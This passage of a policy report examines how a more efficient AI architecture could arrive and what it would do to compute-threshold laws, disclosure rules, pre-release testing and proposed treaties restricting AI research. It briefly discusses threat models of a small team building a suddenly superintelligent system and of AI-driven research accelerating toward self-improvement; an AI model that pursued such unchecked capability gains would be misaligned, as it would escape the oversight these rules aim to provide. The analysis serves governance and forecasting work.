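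By October 2026, several of the best-funded newcomers had released nothing that rivals could test, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised $1.03 billion to pursue an alternative to language models and had no public model. Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded in late 2025, raised $1.1 billion and had published no models or papers. Silver is known for reinforcement learning, so the company may be betting more on a new way of training than on a new architecture. Ilya Sutskever's SSI had released no models, papers or products, and it hasn't revealed its design.

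Silence is weak evidence of failure, since a company with a billion dollars can afford to work in private for years. But it makes these companies hard to monitor, because a frontier developer can't time their models' answers or inspect their weights and has to rely on hiring and gossip.

### What small tests miss

A negative result in a small experiment may only mean the experiment was too small. In the invented example, the design that eventually gained 23-fold was slightly worse than the original at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues warn that real designs of this kind may exist, and researchers who discard everything that loses at small scale would never find them. Some abilities, such as multi-hop reasoning, are also too weak in small models to compare.

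Training every design with the same settings can also hide an advance. Zhao and colleagues' single training recipe prevented them from favouring any new design, but it gave the baseline an advantage. One of their worst results was for attention residuals, a method that lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. It cut the average score by six percentage points. Moonshot still made attention residuals a central part of Kimi K3. The Tencent team had tested one variant, on a 24-layer model with inputs of 1,024 tokens, and Moonshot may have found settings or sizes at which the method works. K3's success doesn't prove that the method helped, but a rival that relied on the Tencent result alone would have dismissed it.

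New designs are also at a disadvantage because developers have spent years improving software for the old one. Sun calculated that linear attention should take less computation than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but found that existing software left much of the chips' capacity unused. AI may be removing this disadvantage. Kimi (2026) says in its launch announcement for K3 that an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising chip software late in development. If other developers can do the same, they will be able to test unfamiliar designs more fairly.

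Most outsiders can't afford the tests that would settle these questions. Each of Tencent's runs at 1.2 billion parameters took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 16 hours on eight AI chips. At the same speed, those chips would need 11 years for one run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the largest size in the invented example. A fair comparison needs at least two such runs, and more if the first settings are wrong.

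Epoch AI found that most of the compute at AI companies goes into experiments, so the richest developers can test far more ideas at close to the size of their products. But they don't necessarily take more risks, because a failed training run costs them more. Epoch suggests that developers with less compute may be more willing to gamble on an unusual design that promises large savings. The most surprising designs may therefore come from companies that can't afford to test them at scale. A richer rival that notices one early can run that test and keep the result to itself.

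## Past progress and forecasts: how likely a sudden shift is

How much a developer should spend on watching for new architectures depends partly on how often they are likely to appear. Language models have had one undisputed architectural shift, the transformer, and forecasters disagree about what to infer from it.

### Efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly better methods reduced the compute that language models need. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, but could use only 231, because the others lacked details such as the amount of training data. They then fitted a scaling law in which a model of fixed size improves the later someone builds it:

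L = A / (N e^(aY))^α + B / (D e^(bY))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and Y the number of years since a reference date. The rates a and b measure how fast new methods make parameters and data more effective. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the combined saving grows at a rate of a + b. The best estimate of that sum was about 1 a year, so the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The 95% range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly saving of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Amodei's fourfold and RAND's threefold rates both lie within that range.

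To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a term for whether a model used it, and found that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. That equals about two years of ordinary progress, or 20% of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credited the transformer with 72% of the gains it could explain. Its 352-fold estimate would still be 59% of the full 22,000-fold total on the same scale. The first study therefore suggests steady accumulation over the decade, while the second suggests a single leap plus minor improvements. Neither estimate is secure, because Ho and colleagues compared models that different teams had built in different ways, and the MIT group's figure is a long extrapolation.

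Ho and colleagues also checked whether progress had sped up, by letting the rate change once at the start of a chosen year. They found a pronounced change for 2017 and slight changes for the other years they tried, from 2016 to 2020. They had few models from before 2017 and warned that their test could miss moderate changes. This method could therefore barely detect the arrival of the transformer, even with years of hindsight and hundreds of published results.

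In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the rate of efficiency improvement by combining many benchmarks instead of relying on text prediction. Its estimates were somewhat higher than those in the earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

### Two recent changes of pace

Ho and colleagues left out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, so their rate doesn't cover reasoning models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index includes them. In late 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score on the index had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The faster period roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, although the estimated turning point, which is uncertain, came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Reasoning models probably explain much of the change, but developers were also spending more on compute, and the index can't separate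 the two effects.

Progress may then have sped up again. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already included the gains from reasoning models. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4.

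METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI doing research work. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. As far as outsiders can tell, neither change of pace required replacing the transformer.

### How often other technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in areas from bridge building to chess programs. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record has been growing by 2 units a year and is then beaten by 200 units after five years, 100 years of progress has arrived in five, so the jump is 95 years.

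Twelve of the trends that AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. The researchers treat this figure as a loose upper bound because they had looked for technologies in which they expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at a separate set of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12 and guessed that about 4, or 8%, would pass the stricter test. These shares cover long histories, and the AI Impacts trends averaged about one clear century-sized jump per thousand years.

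This measure isn't much use for AI because AI improves so fast. The smallest jump that AI Impacts counts is ten years of progress, which at Ho and colleagues' rate would be a 20,000-fold saving in compute. They estimate that the transformer was equal to two years of progress, and the MIT group estimates about six. An architecture can therefore transform the industry without counting as a jump. AI Impacts also found no ten-year jump in image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition and set off the deep-learning boom, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

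A company that wants to anticipate a jump can learn more from what caused past ones. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aircraft broke the record for crossing the Atlantic in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but none could fly far enough to compete. Anyone who had plotted their speed and range could have predicted a sudden fall in crossing times. Similarly, a developer that measured how a new design's gain grows with scale would have some warning before the design overtook the transformer.

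Other jumps gave less warning. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at about that limit, and within two years related materials had reached about 125 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the discovery it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace thinks the discovery is better described as a change in the rate of progress than as a single jump, which makes it the closest match in the study to an architectural shift.

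### A base rate for the next three years

AI's own short record gives a more direct estimate. If the record starts just after AlexNet, in 2012, it covers 14 years and contains one architectural shift. Suppose shifts arrive at random at a constant average rate. With k of them in 14 years, the chance of at least one more within three years is

P = 1 − e^(−3k/14)

For k = 1, the probability is 19%. Counting reasoning models as a second shift raises it to 35%. They don't strictly qualify, because they kept the transformer, but a company that wants to know how often it might be surprised should probably count them.

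The calculation also treats a year of research in 2013 as equal to a year in 2026, when far more people and chips are at work. Suppose instead that the chance of a discovery depends on effort, and that effort grows by a fixed percentage each year even after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find:

| Past shifts counted | No growth in effort | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 19% | 36% | 71% |
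| Transformer and reasoning models | 35% | 59% | 91% |

The growth rates are invented, and nobody has a good measure of how much harder ideas have become to find. If the added difficulty of each new architecture cancels all the extra effort, the first column is right. But that column is also very uncertain because it is based on a single event in 14 years, which gives a standard 95% range of 0.5% to 70% for the three-year chance.

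The risk for a particular company is that a rival gets there first. If five developers are equally likely to find the next architecture and effort isn't growing, each faces about a 16% chance that one of the other four will find it within three years. That seems high enough to justify the modest cost of reading papers and running small trials, whichever column is right.

### What a smooth trend hides

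Most forecasters extend a trend without predicting particular breakthroughs. The trend includes past leaps, so the forecast assumes that new ones will arrive at the same average rate. A 22,000-fold gain over nine years comes to about 3.0-fold a year. If the transformer contributed a one-off 7.2-fold gain, everything else improved by 2.4-fold a year. If it contributed 352-fold, as the MIT group estimates, everything else improved by only 1.6-fold a year. Over three years, these rates give total gains of 28-fold, 15-fold and 4-fold. If the MIT group is right, extending the overall trend will predict seven times too much progress in a three-year period without a leap, and far too little in a period with one.

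The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published several forecasts of this kind. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtracted one from the speed-up, estimated how quickly the result doubles, and projected that growth forward. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast now and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, engineers will be three times as fast in a year as they would be without AI.

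Less than three months later, METR's report led the group to revise its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI:

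| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods agree fairly well, but much of the data comes from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect several methods at once. None of the methods relies on a new architecture, though a new architecture could bring the dates forward.

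The AI 2027 group has predicted some changes too early and others too late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The AI-driven speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario. The group deserves credit for making predictions that people can check, but its record suggests that its forecasts could easily be off by a year or more.

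### How AI researchers could raise the rate of discovery

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. A model's capability depends on compute multipliers and on the amount of compute that goes into training. If total progress doubles but compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments. In the simple case where the two matter equally,

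rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling or tripling the rate takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally put the figure at about 12.

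Ten times the labour would raise the rate of discovery by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If new architectures followed the same rule, the three-year chance would rise from the 19% base rate to 49%. But architectures may depend more on experiments than other improvements do, because a design's advantage sometimes appears only in large training runs. AI can write code for a thousand unusual designs in a day, but training each one still requires chips. If labour had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the same increase in labour would multiply the rate by 1.8 and raise the three-year chance to 32%.

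In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI is equally good at all parts of research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

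AI agents can do some kinds of architecture research more easily than others. An agent can check whether a change lowers the loss, so it can search through variations with little help. It is much harder to check whether an unusual design that does worse in every small test deserves another month of work. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI will speed up routine efficiency gains first and architectural shifts later. But AI can raise the rate of discovery even if it can't write a good paper alone. A researcher with good judgement who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take will also find more of the unusual ones that work.

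### A new design from a small team

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the case for a much more abrupt change. He revives an old scenario in which a small team, using very little compute, builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes expects such a system to come from a more brain-like kind of learning, not from language models. He argues that a much more efficient method must be possible because people learn to reason from far less data than a language model needs.

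Byrnes argues that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that developers can remove only slowly. After a team finds one missing ingredient, something else may still limit progress. But that can't be true of every ingredient, and a team that found the last one might advance very quickly.

Compute is the obvious candidate for the bottleneck. One commenter on the post expected that, around the level of the best humans, each tenfold increase in compute would raise ability by about 1.2 standard deviations. If that rate held throughout, going from 2 to 7.5 standard deviations above the median person would take about 38,000 times as much compute, which a small team doesn't have. Another commenter thought that language models might lack only some extra component. A small team that found it would need to keep it very secret to stay ahead, because the large developers could add it to their existing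 models.

Byrnes can answer that both objections rely on what researchers know about language models, while his case is about a different kind of AI. That also makes his case difficult to test. The transformer, the nearest precedent, came from a large company and gained much of its value when others trained it with more compute. A sudden leap by a few people in a basement seems unlikely within a few years, but developers' monitoring would be worst at catching this kind of leap, because the group would have no product to test and few staff to hire away.

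Many AI researchers have shared Byrnes's doubts about current methods. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most respondents were academics, who rarely see the leading companies' unreleased work, and they answered before the acceleration at Anthropic. The question also didn't define "current approaches". Someone who thought in 2025 that models needed better memory could count a hybrid with linear attention as either the missing piece or an extension of current approaches. The survey therefore shows that most respondents thought something was missing, but it is weak evidence about whether a new architecture would be needed or when anyone would find what was missing.

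### The case for slower change

Past growth in compute suggests slower change than the AI Futures Project expects. According to Ho and colleagues, the compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, while better methods brought a 22,000-fold gain. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute and data. If progress continues to depend mainly on chips and power stations, a burst of good ideas will speed it up less than its discoverers hope.

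However, efficiency and scale are hard to separate. The transformer suited parallel chips so well that it made larger training runs worthwhile, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may miss this benefit. METR also looked for signs that some shortage would soon stop the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns, though Anthropic removed that part of the analysis from the public version.

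Kapoor and colleagues expect gradual change mainly because they think organisations, regulators and habits will set the pace at which AI changes medicine or law. Even if they are right, a shift could change the ranking of the leading AI companies within months, because a developer can adopt a rival's design as soon as its engineers have it working. The same shift could take many years to affect hospitals.

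### How secrecy distorts forecasts

Outsiders usually learn of an advance only when a company releases a product, so their estimates of the pace of progress lag. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included.

Secrecy can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company's internal models improve by one point a month, but it releases one only every six months. A competitor sees a single jump of six points and may look for an architectural breakthrough that never happened. If the company skips a release, the next jump will look twice as large.

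Failures also stay hidden, so if several companies have tried an idea and dropped it, an outsider who has seen only a promising paper will think a shift is closer than it is. When developers stop publishing model sizes and data, studies like that of Ho and colleagues have to exclude their models. Later estimates of efficiency then rely more on open-weight models, which may not improve at the same rate as closed ones.

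METR's assessment is an unusual attempt to get around this. Anthropic gave METR internal data but withheld from readers most of the evidence METR found most informative, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR quotes the company's aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Private data can change that judgement. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

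Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear to be accelerating. But METR took no payment and had seen the data, so the acceleration is probably real, even if its size is uncertain. Competitors can't tell from the public version whether Anthropic also has a better architecture, but seeing that using AI for research has helped a company much like their own may be enough to make them spend more on it.

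## Laws and agreements: what an architectural shift would do to AI rules

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly done this with a compute threshold, so the law applies to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. This works as long as compute is a good guide to what a model can do. An architectural shift would change how capable a model is for a given amount of training compute, and regulators might not find out for months.

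### Why laws count computation

Legal scholar Nicholas Caputo gives the main reasons for basing AI rules on compute in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). A model's ability rises fairly predictably with its training compute. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which officials can track. Only rich companies can afford such runs, so the rules don't burden users and small firms. Barnett and Scher add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that chips are easy to count and come from a concentrated supply chain. Developers also know roughly how large a run will be before it starts, when there is no model to test yet.

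Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 51. A recital in the Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards the total, along with pretraining, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by shifting compute to later stages.

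California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same compute threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

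### What a better design does to a threshold

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which is close to most estimates of past progress. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will then take 10²⁵ after log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. A tenfold gain from a new architecture would have the same effect at once, and ordinary progress would continue from there:

| Time from now | FLOP needed with steady progress | FLOP needed if a tenfold gain arrives now |
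|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 years | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

If a new architecture cut training compute 7.2-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer did, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 1.4 × 10²⁵, still just above the European threshold. With a 352-fold cut, the MIT group's estimate for the transformer, it would take 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirty-fifth of the threshold.

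The company that found the new design would probably stay covered, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to train better models. If it had been training with 10²⁷ FLOP, it would keep doing so and get a model that used to take 10²⁸. Companies that copied the design could fall below the thresholds. One that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have a model as capable as one that used to take 9 × 10²⁵, nine times the European threshold, yet neither threshold would apply to it. The rules would therefore leave out a growing number of companies with models as capable as the ones that originally worried lawmakers.

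So far, people have complained that the European threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it, and that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the 2023 figure. The Commission had not committed to this. Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer remarkable, but it would also make it easier for a capable model built on a better design to stay below it.

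Some gains don't appear in training compute. Reasoning models do better when they use more compute on each answer, and a looped transformer could in principle make extra passes while answering. Caputo suggests also counting the compute used to run a model, with cloud companies reporting unusually heavy use. He concedes this would be more intrusive, because cloud companies would have to learn something about what their customers were doing. It might also fail if people could do dangerous things with a modest amount of compute.

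Caputo also worries about American export controls on advanced chips, which assume that a country without the chips can't build the best models. A tenfold gain would let a Chinese developer with a tenth of an American company's compute match that company's previous model. Since the American company could use the same gain, the controls would still slow Chinese developers relative to American ones, but they would do much less to keep any particular ability out of China.

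Caputo wrote after several companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, and he thought the leaders might soon lose their advantage to many smaller firms. But developers have kept building larger models, and a handful of companies still make the best ones. His argument about thresholds doesn't depend on that forecast, because a method that reaches the same ability with less compute weakens thresholds even if building larger models still works.

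### Updating the number or replacing it

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The European law works this way. Passing 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The Commission must also update the threshold as technology advances, which it can do through a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make the changes.

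Procedures like these can keep up with steady progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of only 1.7 in six months. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a treaty to ban the largest training runs, would also have lowered its limit as algorithms improved.

A sudden gain is harder to deal with, mainly because regulators must first find out about it. The developer that found it has strong commercial reasons to keep it secret, and outsiders' methods of estimating a model's size and efficiency are too rough to reveal even a twofold change. The Commission might keep using the old threshold until the secret got out. If it then lowered the threshold tenfold, the rules would also cover many much less capable models built the old way.

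An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. A test for help with biological weapons, for example, works the same way on a transformer as on anything that replaces it. But someone has to decide which models to test. Caputo notes that the Act doesn't make clear which models count as general-purpose, and that officials can't evaluate everything that might qualify. He expected the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff in the law. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Caputo suggests testing models in groups, automating the tests, and following the few promising lines of research instead of every company that pursues them.

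Tests also come late. A regulator can test a partly trained model, but by then the developer has chosen the architecture and committed the chips.

Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of models. A developer that spends billions of dollars on AI research would then have the same obligations whatever architecture it used. SB 53's revenue test is a small step in this direction, although a company has to pass the compute threshold as well. But revenue is a poor measure for this purpose. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion before it had published a model, and a law based on sales wouldn't cover it until it had something to sell. A test based on research spending would. Like every other rule discussed here, it would still miss the small, cheap team that Byrnes imagines.

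The best arrangement is probably to apply the law to companies with large research budgets, and to use compute and test results to decide how closely officials examine each of their models. This would cost more to run than a single numerical threshold, and companies would argue about what counts as AI research.

### What governments can see before a release

Several laws now require developers to give governments some information about models they use only internally. This matters because a company could use a model built on a new architecture for months before selling it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that California's SB 53 requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. The EU's code of practice, which developers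 can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models. Neither specifies what the developer has to disclose about the model.

Charnock and colleagues' own list of useful disclosures includes scores on tests of AI research ability, the share of a company's computing that goes to internal models, how long models work without human supervision, and any sudden jump in a dangerous skill. It doesn't include architecture, so a regulator who received all of this might notice that something had changed but would have to ask the company what it was.

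The list also shows why companies resist. A figure for internal computing could reveal a large training run long before the model's release, and a sharp rise could prompt rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and showing the details to auditors and regulators in confidence. That would protect the secrets from competitors only if the regulators' own security was good. An office that held the designs of every leading model would be a more valuable target than any single company, and would need one of the higher security levels in RAND's scheme.

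The EU can learn the most about architecture. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, developers have to document a model's architecture and parameter count, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. But because the notice concerns compute and the documentation describes a particular model, a company that had tested a new architecture in small models and hadn't yet planned a large run wouldn't have to tell the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before their release, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

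In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to license models, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works as a licensing system. In November the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't easily judge what officials examine.

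Thirty days is short compared with the time that companies keep finished models to themselves. After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release the model. Under the 2026 framework, officials could have had access for the last 30 of those days, starting more than six months after training ended. They would have tested the model's behaviour, which doesn't require knowing how it works inside. Company staff can also use a model well before officials get access. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that its employees used Mythos widely while it was still in development.

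Critics of the voluntary approach want models evaluated earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into unreleased models. They asked for compulsory independent tests both before companies deploy a model internally and before they sell it. A year earlier, AI Frontiers made the milder proposal of extending the government's voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development.

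*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could arrange evaluations of advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress leaves stronger state laws in place, California's compute threshold will still matter after a federal law passes.

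| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of any advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

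The SAFE AI Act is the most likely of the three to alert officials early to a new architecture, because an evaluator who works inside a company can hear about an experiment long before anyone trains a product with it. That would depend on which meetings and documents the evaluators could see. A company that already keeps its own staff out of sensitive projects would surely try to keep evaluators out too. Most of the bill's measures also would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act's approval process would not begin until the developer had a model to release.

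No law in force requires a developer to report a research result, and neither do any of the bills as Hashim and colleagues describe them. If a company discovered that a new design was ten times as efficient in small tests, it could lawfully wait to tell any government until it planned or finished a large model.

### Restricting the research itself

Some researchers think governments should control algorithmic ideas as well as chips. Barnett and Scher's agenda, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. It concentrates on a scenario in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development and eventually use them. MIRI expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with methods like today's. Barnett and Scher ask how developers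 could protect their algorithmic secrets, when governments should restrict publication, and how rules, funding or social norms could discourage people from making training cheaper. They also ask whether denying people chips pushes them to find better algorithms, which would partly undermine chip controls.

The research agenda leaves most of these questions open. Six months later, MIRI turned some of the ideas into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ban would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

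Governments would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Better algorithms would make this limit less effective. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, work that takes 16 chips today will fit on one chip after about two and a half years. A new architecture that was 16 times more efficient would have the same effect immediately. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer as an example of a leap that could come with little warning, and add that an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start. They conclude that limits on compute can't hold for long unless research stops as well.

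According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would cover methods that significantly raise general ability or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". An international body would either monitor such research or prohibit it. The version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader. Its *Article VIII* covers any improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods, and its *Article II* lists architectures among those methods. *Article VIII* also covers research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, and countries couldn't fund, teach or publish research in the banned category. A small change such as the learned word-order settings in *LeRoPE* would probably be legal under the first version but would fall under official control in the second.

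Inspectors would look for forbidden research partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would also have to submit the code for inspectors to check against a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar architecture would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules. This is the only arrangement considered here that would reliably show officials a new architecture before a large model used it. It would also show American methods to Chinese inspectors and vice versa, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

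Caputo considered this kind of control several months before the draft appeared. He thought it was unlikely to work for long and would do too much harm. Officials wouldn't know which ideas to control until it was too late. If researchers had to register every promising idea with the government, they would get less done, and the government would gain a power it could easily abuse. He also argued that ideas spread quickly regardless of the rules, citing DeepSeek, which matched o1 within a few months with little information about how o1 worked. He would accept restrictions only in very narrow and dangerous areas. Otherwise he prefers tools such as patent buyouts, in which a government pays an inventor for the rights to an invention.

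DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence than Caputo suggests. OpenAI had already shown every competitor that the method worked by selling o1, and it seems to have kept the main idea secret for about ten months before that. Unlike a ban on publication alone, a treaty that banned such work everywhere would also reduce the number of people who might find the idea independently.

His concern about abuse is harder to answer. Both sides cite as a precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. AI research is also much closer to ordinary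 work than bomb design is, so engineers trying to cut a chatbot's running costs may well find something that makes dangerous models cheaper.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because as few as one to ten people might control a superhuman AI. This argument persuades only readers who expect superhuman AI soon. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign an agreement like theirs.

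AI's growing part in research also makes the treaty harder to enforce. The treaty depends on capable researchers being few enough for inspectors to interview, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments would need more invasive controls once AI could do much of the research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point may be close. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people asked existing models to do, on chips that the treaty would otherwise leave in normal use.

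### Whether rivals may warn each other

Less drastically, a company that finds a dangerous design might warn its competitors. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A warning isn't an agreement, but regular private contact between competitors about unreleased products can help a plaintiff argue that they have an agreement.

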